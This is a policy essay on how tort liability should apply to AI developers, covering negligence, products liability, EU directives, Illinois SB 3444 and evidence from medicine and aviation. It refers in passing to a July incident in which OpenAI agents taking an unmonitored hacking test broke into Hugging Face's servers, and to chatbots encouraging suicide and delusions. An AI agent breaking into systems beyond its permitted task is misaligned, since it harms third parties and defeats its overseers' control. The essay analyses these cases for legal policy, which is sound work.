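Ramakrishnan's proposal builds on an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man in the street. He could not show what the workers had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan would treat some AI behaviour similarly, such as a model encouraging a user to commit suicide or doing something that would be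 a serious crime if a person did it. The jury could infer carelessness but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

Breaking into another company's servers would easily qualify. Hugging Face could therefore have taken the question of breach to a jury even if OpenAI had published nothing about its missing monitors. This largely answers the Future of Life Institute's complaint about hidden evidence. It also helps with the shortage of independent experts, since many people who understand these systems used to work for the companies or depend on them for access. A developer with good records of its precautions could still win, which it could not do under strict liability.

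Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the doctrine has a drawback. Claimants who do not have to prove carelessness have less reason to investigate it, and such investigations can expose dangerous practices to the public and regulators. He thinks it would be unfair to place the burden of that public service on injured people, and expects many to investigate anyway because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages.

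### Products liability and models used only inside the lab

Products liability already lets some claimants recover without proving carelessness, and one court has treated a chatbot as a product. But products liability applies only after a product has been sold or otherwise distributed. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that doesn't distribute its model but uses it as a sales agent on internet message boards. The agent encourages a man's delusions about his brother, and the man attacks his brother. The developer used the model to make money but never distributed it, so the brother would have to sue in negligence.

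The same gap appears when a developer's careless storage lets a thief steal a model's weights, or when the developer lends a copy to a testing organisation that a criminal has infiltrated. It may also appear when a developer gives a model away without a commercial motive. Courts could stretch the meaning of "distribution" to cover these cases, but because everyone in the chain of distribution can be liable for a defective product, a hobbyist who put a free model into an app might then owe as much as the company that trained it.

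Ramakrishnan also objects that products liability directs attention to the finished product, while the mistake may lie in how people tested or supervised it. This objection would apply even to models on sale. When a claimant in California alleges a defective design, jurors may have to weigh the design's risks and benefits and consider whether a safer alternative was feasible. This approach is sensible for a ladder, but it is poorly suited to judging the decision of OpenAI's staff on 27 June to let the test continue, because no change to the model's design would have corrected their judgement.

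He is open to products liability as an addition to negligence, but not as a replacement. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) go further in *Untangling AI Liability*, arguing that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different rules, whether negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation. This approach is attractive because a medical chatbot and an escaped hacking agent have little in common, but an agent that can do many jobs could fall under several rules at once, and lawyers would spend time arguing about which one applied.

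### The European directives

The European Union has focused mainly on products liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace a 1985 law, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

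Claimants must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the company refuses. It will also presume one if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, which is close to Ramakrishnan's proposal. In technically complex cases, it can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

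The directive is less strict than it may sound, because in most member states a company can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer of an unpredictable agent would try this defence, but showing that its own engineers had missed the defect would not be enough.

The EU's product liability directive may cover some models that are never released. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither marketed a product nor put it into service, but "putting into service" includes the first use of an unmarketed product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A lawyer could argue that this includes a company's own use of an agent. Even so, the directive would not help a victim like Hugging Face, because only human beings can claim under it. It covers death, injury, and damage to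 property or data, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes or to data used for professional purposes.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing under national negligence laws. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, to presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The presumption would have made it easier to link a skipped test to an injury, much as the reasoning in *Zuchowicz* does in some American courts. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

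If an agent attacked a European company's servers, the company's claim would therefore depend largely on national law. The company might do better in France than Hugging Face would in California, because French law requires people to compensate others for harm they cause through fault and has no general economic loss rule.

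## The objection that liability would make AI less safe

The usual argument for liability is that developers facing large bills for accidents will try harder to prevent them. They can also reduce their legal bills by knowing less about their models, saying less about their accidents or moving risky work to firms that are harder to sue. Some people who worry about this still support liability.

### Tests and written warnings

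Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence liability, also explains how it could backfire. If a safety test shows that a model is dangerous and the model later injures someone, the victim can use the test report to help prove that the model caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge may justify punitive damages. A company that cares only about money may therefore skip the test, or stop investigating after the first bad result. It has a similar reason to discourage engineers from putting warnings in writing and to avoid publishing research on its models' faults.

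Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive. But federal agencies can order the makers of chemicals, cars and household goods to test their products or report hazards, while AI developers face much weaker regulation. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and everyone else relies on them to discover what their models might do.

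Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. Left unrepaired, the flaw has a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A test costing $0.5 million would find the flaw, and the repair would cost $30 million. Testing the model, and repairing it if necessary, costs $3.5 million on average and prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a careful company would do it. But suppose victims win only one case in five when there are no test results to help them. A company that skips the test then expects to pay only $1 million in damages, which is $2.5 million less than it would expect to spend on testing and repair.

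Liability has not made anyone less safe in this example. A company that nobody could sue would expect to pay nothing, so it would have even less reason to test and repair the model. The objection is stronger if, without liability, the company would have run the test for its own purposes and published the results. Fear of lawsuits could then deprive other developers and the public of useful knowledge.

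The best reply is that skipping an obvious test is itself careless. If courts followed *Zuchowicz* and let juries infer causation from a skipped test, victims might win four cases in five. The company would then expect to pay $4 million for skipping the test, so it would do better to run it.

Test results can also help a developer defend itself. Adam Raine, a teenager, killed himself, allegedly after ChatGPT encouraged him. His family accuses OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answered that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including on users' mental health, and pointed to a safety scorecard it had published.

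This reply works well for tests that other developers already run. It works less well for the research Ramakrishnan considers most urgent, into dangers that nobody understands yet, because a jury is unlikely to blame a company for omitting a test that no one had invented.

Strict liability would remove only part of the problem, because evidence that the company knew of a danger could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become more damaging to the company, because the victim would have little else to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If customers can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs that may later connect the model to a cyberattack. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model privately, and victims will struggle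 to show which model the attacker used. Both rules therefore give the developer a legal incentive to choose the riskier release, although under negligence it must also consider that a jury may find the release careless.

### Hidden incidents

A developer may also keep quiet about an accident, particularly if the victim has not noticed it. If it admits the accident, it may still avoid explaining the causes to other developers, because a frank explanation would help a claimant's lawyers. Any liability rule creates this incentive, but negligence gives the company an extra reason to conceal what its staff knew and decided.

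OpenAI's behaviour after the July breach gives the objection some support. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, and California's attorney general later alleged that the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of its incidents and had given him little new evidence. However, OpenAI did publish a detailed technical report within about five weeks of discovering that its agents were responsible, even though Hugging Face could have sued.

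If those allegations are true, OpenAI was less open than it appeared, but they don't show that fear of lawsuits was the reason. A company immune from suit would still have reasons to hide incidents, because they embarrass it, worry its customers and attract regulators. Lawsuits can also expose hidden incidents, because a claimant's lawyers can demand internal documents.

A more direct answer is to make reporting compulsory. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Illinois also strengthens protection for whistleblowers, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances new AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*. That makes concealment riskier, because any employee who knows about an incident might report it. But these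 laws cover the most powerful models and the most serious risks, so developers could still keep the lessons of smaller accidents to themselves.

### Juries and visible precautions

The law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in 2023 about lawsuits over chatbots that make up damaging statements about real people (*"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, The Volokh Conspiracy). Each side would bring expert witnesses, and he doubts that jurors would be good at telling strong expert evidence from weak, so they might wrongly conclude that a safer design was feasible. He expects companies to protect themselves by limiting what their models say about named people, even when it is accurate.

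Too much caution can also make people less safe, as when the safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack. Fear of liability may not have prompted those safeguards, but it would give developers a reason to add more.

Companies might also choose precautions that look good in court over ones that work. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest essay, warns of "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. The essay makes this point about state safety rules, but negligence suits could have the same effect if written policies impressed jurors more than a working monitor did. The problem is mainly one for negligence, because a strictly liable company owes compensation however careful it looks. Paperwork could help it only against punitive damages.

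The claimant's lawyers are a partial safeguard because they have a strong incentive to show that a company did not carry out the precautions it documented. In a case about the July breach, they would ask why OpenAI monitored most of its internal coding agents but not the agents taking a hacking test. Jurors could understand that question without much technical knowledge.

Weil and Arnold (2025) add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a proposed state policy, that liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Detailed regulation would require legislators to decide in advance which precautions work, although experts are still working that out. Under liability, a court judges the company's precautions after the accident, when more of the facts are known. This is an advantage, but it depends on juries being right reasonably often.

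Volokh answers his own objection by pointing out that the same worries apply to other industries. Juries already decide whether complicated products could have been safer, and the law does not try to encourage innovation by exempting makers of driverless cars from such claims. This shows that courts tolerate the problem, though not that they have solved it. The AI Frontiers essay argues that it would be better for Congress to set uniform rules, because judges may lack technical expertise and society has not yet settled what it expects of AI. It adds that courts will probably have to decide if Congress does nothing.

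### Insurance and smaller developers

Volokh also worries about the cost of failed lawsuits, because a company must pay lawyers and experts even when it wins. If there are many such claims, insurers may refuse to cover AI developers. The richest companies could pay their own losses, but new competitors might stay out of the market. AI Frontiers similarly argues that large developers have compliance teams to handle state laws, while small ones may be unable to keep track of fifty sets of rules. According to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator made this argument on behalf of "Little Tech" when they opposed the liability provisions of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

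This could happen under any liability rule. Strict liability would make developers pay for more accidents, while negligence cases would usually cost more to litigate because the two sides must argue about whether the developer took reasonable care.

Volokh and the investors are mostly concerned about innovation and competition. Their argument is about safety only if the smaller companies that leave the market were more careful than the large ones or would have invented better safeguards, which may be true of some. But a small company may also be unable to compensate the people it harms.

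Immunity would not create an insurance market because, as Weil and Arnold point out, a company has no reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring. They accept that litigation can become excessive where injuries are common even with good care, as in medicine. They would let companies and their customers divide most of the risk by contract. They expect fewer wasteful lawsuits over extreme harms, because such harms are rare and easy to recognise.

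Small companies cannot afford to train the most powerful models. The concern is more realistic for small businesses that adapt someone else's model, especially if large developers use contracts to pass liability on to them, as the Future of Life Institute says they do.

### Less careful developers and other countries

Liability could also move dangerous work to less careful companies. In a discussion of AI liability on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a reader asked whether tort law had encouraged businesses to move offshore, and was told that oil tanker companies often set up a separate corporation for each ship so that there is no entity to sue. An AI company could similarly give its riskiest tests to a subsidiary with few assets. Claimants would have to persuade a court to disregard the separation between the two companies, which courts do reluctantly, or show that the parent itself had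 been careless.

Moving the head office out of state would do less to avoid liability. When critics of SB 1047 warned that AI companies would leave California, the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that it covered every company doing business there, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. Under ordinary tort law, too, a Californian injured by an agent can often sue its developer in California if the developer does related business there, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

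This reply doesn't help against a foreign developer that publishes a model's weights and has no assets in the United States, because a victim who won in court would have nothing to collect. Abolishing liability would not make that developer more careful either, but it would remove a cost that only its American competitors bear. The objection therefore depends on how much work liability would drive abroad, and neither the reader's question nor the reply includes an estimate. A developer trying to avoid paying at all has an incentive to move work abroad under both negligence and strict liability. The incentive is probably stronger under strict liability, where careful developers have more to pay.

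### Contracts instead of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in early 2025, that American innovation has often flourished where liability was limited. His examples include COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software companies have mostly avoided tort liability by disclaiming it in their terms of service, but Ball thinks courts may not let AI developers do the same. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reports that OpenAI later hired him, in June 2026, as head of strategic futures.

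Ball would rely heavily on contracts to divide liability. Each time a business wanted to use an AI agent, its AI would negotiate with the developer's AI over who would pay for which losses. A florist would get more generous terms than a hospital because less could go wrong. Developers that took part would be protected from tort claims, and their customers would know in advance what compensation they could expect. Ball contrasts this with the "casino dynamics" of the courts, where a few lucky people win large sums.

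In the discussion on Hyperdimensional, a commenter called Cullen objected to Ball that many victims have no contract with the developer. He argued that if a careless developer injures a bystander, one of them has to bear the loss, and the developer was much better placed to prevent it. Cullen agreed that litigation is too expensive, but said the expense usually hurts the victim more than the company, so he would make lawsuits cheaper instead of abolishing them.

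Ball replied that a contract can include compensation for outsiders, and that injuries to complete bystanders are probably rare. That does not fully answer Cullen, because outsiders have no say in the terms. Hugging Face did have a contract with OpenAI, but it was unrelated to the hacking test.

Ball also concedes that his system would not suit catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic. He doubts that tort law does much to prevent them either, because the losses are so extreme that managers tend to avoid thinking about them. Cullen is also somewhat sceptical that negligence liability can manage such risks. If they are right, governments need more than liability to deal with the worst disasters, but this is a poor reason to remove liability for smaller ones.

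Ball considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator, perhaps like the US Food and Drug Administration, in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. Or companies or a standards body could write down the industry's best practices, and any developer that followed them would have a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability. In an article reproduced on the California State Senate's *In The News* page, Ball calls a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to support.

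### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a bill that would have given AI developers a safe harbour from liability for catastrophes. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed the bill.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, applied to "critical harms". These were disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage to property. A powerful model also had to cause or materially enable the harm in one of two ways:

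- The harm came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acted without meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it.

A model counted as powerful if it was trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or had a computing cost above $100 million. The developer of such a model would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had met two other conditions. It had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its safety assessments at the time of release.

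The protocol would have summarised how the developer tested for critical harms, what results would worry it and how it would respond. But the bill did not say how good the tests had to be. The developer had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside assessors, so it could apparently comply by saying it would not use any. It could also redact trade secrets and proprietary information. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify in other ways, such as by agreeing to follow EU safety requirements or giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

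The size threshold would have produced strange results. If an agent's crime killed 99 people, their families could sue the developer for carelessness, but if it killed 100, they would have to prove that the developer had been reckless or had intended the harm. The July breach was the kind of autonomous conduct the bill described, but it did far too little damage to meet the threshold, so Hugging Face would have kept whatever claim it had.

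The bill would also have strengthened the incentive to avoid evidence. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a developer that found a serious danger in testing and released the model anyway could lose its immunity, while one that never looked for the danger would probably keep it. A developer would also have had to follow its own protocol, which would have given it good reason to promise little in it.

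Munis (2026) reported several criticisms of the bill in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and supported a rival bill with safety plans and incident reporting. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind does not usually matter when it engages in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove with AI. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly complete protection in exchange for very little. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while allowing people and businesses to use the technology.

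By May, OpenAI had changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony in which its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had said nothing about the safe harbour. Her account is hard to accept at face value, because the safe harbour was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

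The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page shows that the Senate extended its deadline three times and then returned it to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. On 6 July the governor instead signed SB 315, which requires outside audits of large developers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

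### Privileges for incident reports

Legislators could reduce the incentive to hide evidence without making developers immune from liability. One way is to give incident reports a legal privilege, so that claimants could not use them in court. American law does something similar for air crashes. Claimants seeking damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause, but they can generally use the facts its investigators gathered.

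For AI, a privilege could cover a developer's analysis of what went wrong but not its logs, test results and ordinary emails. With such a privilege, OpenAI could have discussed its mistakes in its technical report without worrying that a jury would read the discussion. Hugging Face could still have obtained the logs and questioned OpenAI's staff.

A broader privilege would be dangerous. Most of what outsiders know about the July breach comes from OpenAI's own account, and a claimant who could not use that account would have to reconstruct the events at great expense. Companies might also put embarrassing facts into privileged reports to hide them. The law would therefore have to provide that a fact does not become privileged just because it appears in a report. Even with that limit, a privilege would encourage disclosure only by companies that fear lawsuits more than bad publicity.

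### Safe harbours and industry standards

Cullen objects that Ball's second compromise would make following industry standards conclusive proof of reasonable care, whereas now it is only evidence. The companies that write the standards have a financial interest in keeping them low, and a jury could no longer find a company negligent if it had met them. He is more open to standards that a public body helps to set.

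AI Frontiers describes one such bill, California's SB 813, which would shield developers that comply with third-party standards. Outside standards are better than a company's own protocol, but they can quickly become outdated as agents gain new abilities. A developer that has met the standard has no legal reason to do more. Weil and Arnold therefore oppose broad protection in return for modest duties such as transparency or outside verification. They would let developers present compliance as evidence, as negligence law already allows.

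As a middle course, a legislature could presume that a developer was careful if it met a demanding public standard, but let the claimant rebut this by showing that the developer knew the standard was inadequate. This would make verdicts more predictable and protect developers from some jury errors. But it would again reward developers for not learning about dangers the standard had missed, unless the claimant could also rebut the presumption by showing that the developer should have known about them.

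### Penalties for not looking

Legislators could also increase developers' liability for failing to investigate harm. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a developer that causes harm and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose it. He would consider similar penalties for developers that fail to hire competent independent investigators. After certain catastrophes, the directors and officers of a company that had hired no such investigators might have to pay personally.

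He also suggests that a company and its leaders could face extra liability if the company did not use a precaution that a comparable developer already uses, and this plausibly led to a catastrophe. This goes further than *The T.J. Hooper*, because a single careful company could raise the standard for the others. But a precaution that works for one model may be useless for another, so courts would have to decide which developers were comparable.

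All of these penalties depend on somebody discovering the harm and winning a lawsuit. If a company can hide nine incidents out of ten, concealment stays profitable until the penalty for the one that is discovered reaches about ten times the harm. Courts might strike down awards that large, and many victims would never learn that they had a claim.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change can fully counteract the incentives that liability creates. In a 2024 article in *The Wall Street Journal*, he argued that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. He now thinks dangerous abilities are emerging, which is one reason he wants independent checks before an accident. If the law also required developers to investigate risks, a company could no longer avoid creating evidence by deciding not to run a test.

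## What liability did to safety in medicine, medical implants and aviation

Lawsuits over AI agents are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on safety. But patients and pilots have been suing for decades, and researchers have studied what happened when the threat of lawsuits grew or shrank.

### Malpractice suits and the quality of care

American doctors are liable in negligence for careless treatment, but the risk of a lawsuit varies a lot by state and specialty. If liability makes doctors more careful, patients should do better where that risk is higher. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of this question published since 1990. The studies' measures of risk included insurance premiums, successful claims and state laws limiting damages.

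| What the studies measured | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

(Some studies count in more than one row.) Mello and her colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal JAMA, objected that the review may have missed a real effect because it grouped subtle changes in state law with other measures of risk. Doctors often don't know how much liability they face, so they may not react to a small legal change.

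Later work did find an effect. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospitals had more preventable injuries and complications after states capped damages for pain, suffering and other non-financial harm. Five states, including Texas and Florida, adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, posted by the consumer group Public Citizen, Zabinski and Black compared the change in those five states with the change in control states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to all the states.

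*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found no decline in care after caps on damages, but it did find signs that care improved when states changed the law to expect higher clinical standards. If this is right, the standard of care matters more than the size of the award, which is a reason not to let AI companies set their own standard through industry custom. Evidence about motorists is also mixed after nearly a dozen studies, according to an article in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship.

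Liability may have little effect on doctors because they seldom pay for their mistakes. The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, also writing in Jotwell, reports that only 2% to 3% of people hurt by medical error ever seek compensation. When a patient does win, an insurer usually pays, and doctors' premiums tend to depend more on their specialty and location than on their own record. Licensing boards and hospital inspectors also push doctors to be careful, so there is less for lawsuits to improve.

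A large AI developer might respond more strongly, because it could have to pay much of an award itself and faces weaker regulation. But researchers would find the effect much harder to measure. Engstrom estimates that about 1% of the 35 million Americans hospitalized each year suffer malpractice, and even with that many injuries to study, researchers disagree about liability's effect. Serious AI accidents are so rare that researchers could not tell from a similar study whether liability had prevented any.

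### Admitting errors at the University of Michigan

Many hospitals have kept quiet about their errors for fear of lawsuits, as AI developers might. In July 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began admitting fault and offering compensation when it found an error. It investigated when a patient complained or staff reported an injury, and if it found no error, it explained its conclusion and was prepared to defend itself in court.

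Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, examined 1,131 claims made between 1995 and 2007. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 hospital discharges and outpatient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. Total liability costs fell by 59% relative to the health system's revenue.

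The number of incidents staff reported to the hospital's risk managers also rose, from 2,660 in the 2001 financial year to 15,650 in 2008. Reports had already been rising before the programme began, from a low of 360 in 1998, so the programme cannot explain the whole increase. But the increase shows that employees will report mistakes even when the hospital may use their reports to compensate patients.

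The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan at the time, perhaps partly because of a 1994 state law that capped some damages. The health system also employed nearly all its doctors and owned its insurer, so it could settle claims in its own name and seldom had to report individual doctors to a national database. Doctors elsewhere may have more to lose by admitting a mistake. It is unclear whether injured patients were better off, because the number receiving compensation fell from about 53 to 32 a year. Safer care could explain the drop, but so could patients accepting an apology when they were entitled to money.

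In a later, better-designed study in Massachusetts, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs*, Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) compared four hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and no hospital's liability trends got worse. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* describes another study, in which only 5% of 989 injuries led to a malpractice claim or lawsuit. The results suggest that hospitals can afford to be honest about injuries, though the large savings in Michigan may have had other causes.

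Researchers know much less about whether these programmes make patients safer. In 2019, Engstrom called this the most crucial open question. A 2024 review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, covered 17 studies of ways to reduce complaints and claims, including five on disclosure programmes. None of the studies examined deaths or illness among patients. Hospitals have also struggled to be consistently honest. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, blame this partly on people's tendency to stay quiet and hope that trouble will pass.

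Like a hospital, an AI developer holds most of the evidence about what went wrong. OpenAI promptly admitted its role in the July breach, and Hugging Face did not sue. That is encouraging, but it is a single case between two companies that already did business together.

A developer may have more to lose than a hospital by admitting harm. A patient knows which hospital treated her, even if she doesn't know that anyone made a mistake, but a stranger whose computers an agent has entered may never learn whose agent it was. The developer's admission could therefore create a claim that nobody would otherwise have brought. Hospital managers also worried that admissions would prompt new claims, since so few injured patients seek compensation, and this worry proved largely unfounded. But hospitals faced a steady flow of injuries that they could afford to settle one at a time. A developer whose agents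 had harmed thousands of companies at once could not assume that admitting it would be cheap.

### Reporting mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident there. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

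The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a scheme for reporting such mistakes. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Staff at its Aviation Safety Reporting System remove names and other identifying details before sharing findings from the reports.

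A pilot who accidentally breaks a flying rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the report itself to punish the pilot, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record the violation. It can also impose a penalty if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that the pilot was unfit to fly, or if the agency has found the pilot in violation within the previous five years.

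The scheme does not protect the pilot from negligence claims by injured passengers, and NASA passes accident reports to the authorities with the names included. This differs from the privilege for accident reports that legislators could give AI developers. The scheme covers near misses, in which there is usually nobody to compensate, and the regulator gives up punishing some of them in exchange for information.

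AI developers have near misses to report too. A report on the June takeover of OpenAI's package service could have warned other developers and might have led OpenAI's own managers to take the problem more seriously. (Nuclear operators exchange such lessons partly by inspecting one another's plants.)

But immunity would probably be worth less to an AI developer than to a pilot. A pilot who strays from the assigned altitude has good reason to report it first, because an air traffic controller may have seen it on radar. An AI company's near miss usually happens on its own computers, where no regulator is watching. Unless the law also required reporting or gave inspectors access, the company could avoid punishment more easily by staying silent. Confidentiality would also be harder to provide, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a few companies build the most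 powerful agents. Reports from individual engineers might work better than reports from companies, but an engineer who described an unusual incident could still be easy to identify.

### Lawsuits over jaw implants

In the 1980s Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint. The implants began to break apart, patients lost bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a total of a few thousand dollars from the product.

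Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants, as did several other large suppliers. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

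Galasso and Luo measured how this affected invention by examining 46,645 American patents on medical devices, applied for between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, which had prompted most of the lawsuits, and compared other implants with devices that stay outside the body or are used only briefly. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the other devices. American companies cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. This suggests that the shortage of materials was an important cause of the fall, and not just patients' fear of implants. The published version, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo 2022), reached the same conclusion.

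Some of the missing inventions might have failed as badly as Vitek's, so fewer patents do not necessarily mean worse care. Galasso and Luo put the lost benefit to patients, hospitals and manufacturers at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they did not fully subtract the harm from injuries that dangerous new implants would have caused.

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which lets suppliers of raw materials for implants have lawsuits dismissed early, but only if they did not help design or make the implant and their material was not defective. Implant patents recovered within about five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, partly because implant makers were also finding new suppliers and offering to cover suppliers' legal costs.

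Liability does not always discourage invention. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier studies in which greater liability was associated with more research spending or more patents on average, apparently because companies looked for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, which Galasso and Luo published in 2026, examines lawsuits over the products of leading medical device companies. These companies introduced fewer new devices in the categories that attracted lawsuits, but the decline did not spread to other categories and their patenting did not slow.

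Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the DuPont problem could recur. A large developer might earn very little from a start-up that uses its model to schedule surgery, yet be the only company worth suing if a patient died. The developer could easily avoid that risk by refusing to supply hospitals and selling its model elsewhere, but patients would then lose a useful product.

The comparison is weaker on who understood the danger. DuPont knew little about jaw joints, and it had told its customers to rely on their own medical judgement. An AI developer often knows more about its model's faults than the start-up does, and those faults remain in the finished product. If Congress protected AI suppliers on the terms of the 1998 act, a company that only rented out computers might qualify. OpenAI would not have qualified in July, because the agents were its own.

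### Old aircraft and the 1994 act

American makers of small aircraft could once be sued over any plane they had ever built, including planes from the 1930s. In the 1980s Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft and blamed the cost of liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the manufacturer once an aircraft was 18 years old. The limit applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that do not fly scheduled services. AVweb's *GARA* explains that people who were not aboard can still sue, as can anyone injured because the manufacturer knowingly hid safety information from the FAA.

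*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that a typical manufacturer faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year in the early 1980s, but only 80 in 2001. Cessna and Piper resumed production soon after the act passed, and the industry's output rose substantially. The act probably helped, though the strong economy of the late 1990s would have increased demand for private planes anyway.

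Accidents also fell. Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from official records for 1982 to 2003. They included extra aircraft that had crashed and corrected for this in their calculations. They compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the act, allowing for differences in age and model. Losing the right to sue reduced a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%, from roughly 0.74% a year to 0.66%. The result was similar when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the act passed. In the published version, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), the reduction is 13.6%.

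The proposed explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm. Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer had more reason to avoid a crash. They flew much less at night and retired some old planes sooner, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Part of the gain came from flying less, a change in activity level rather than in care.

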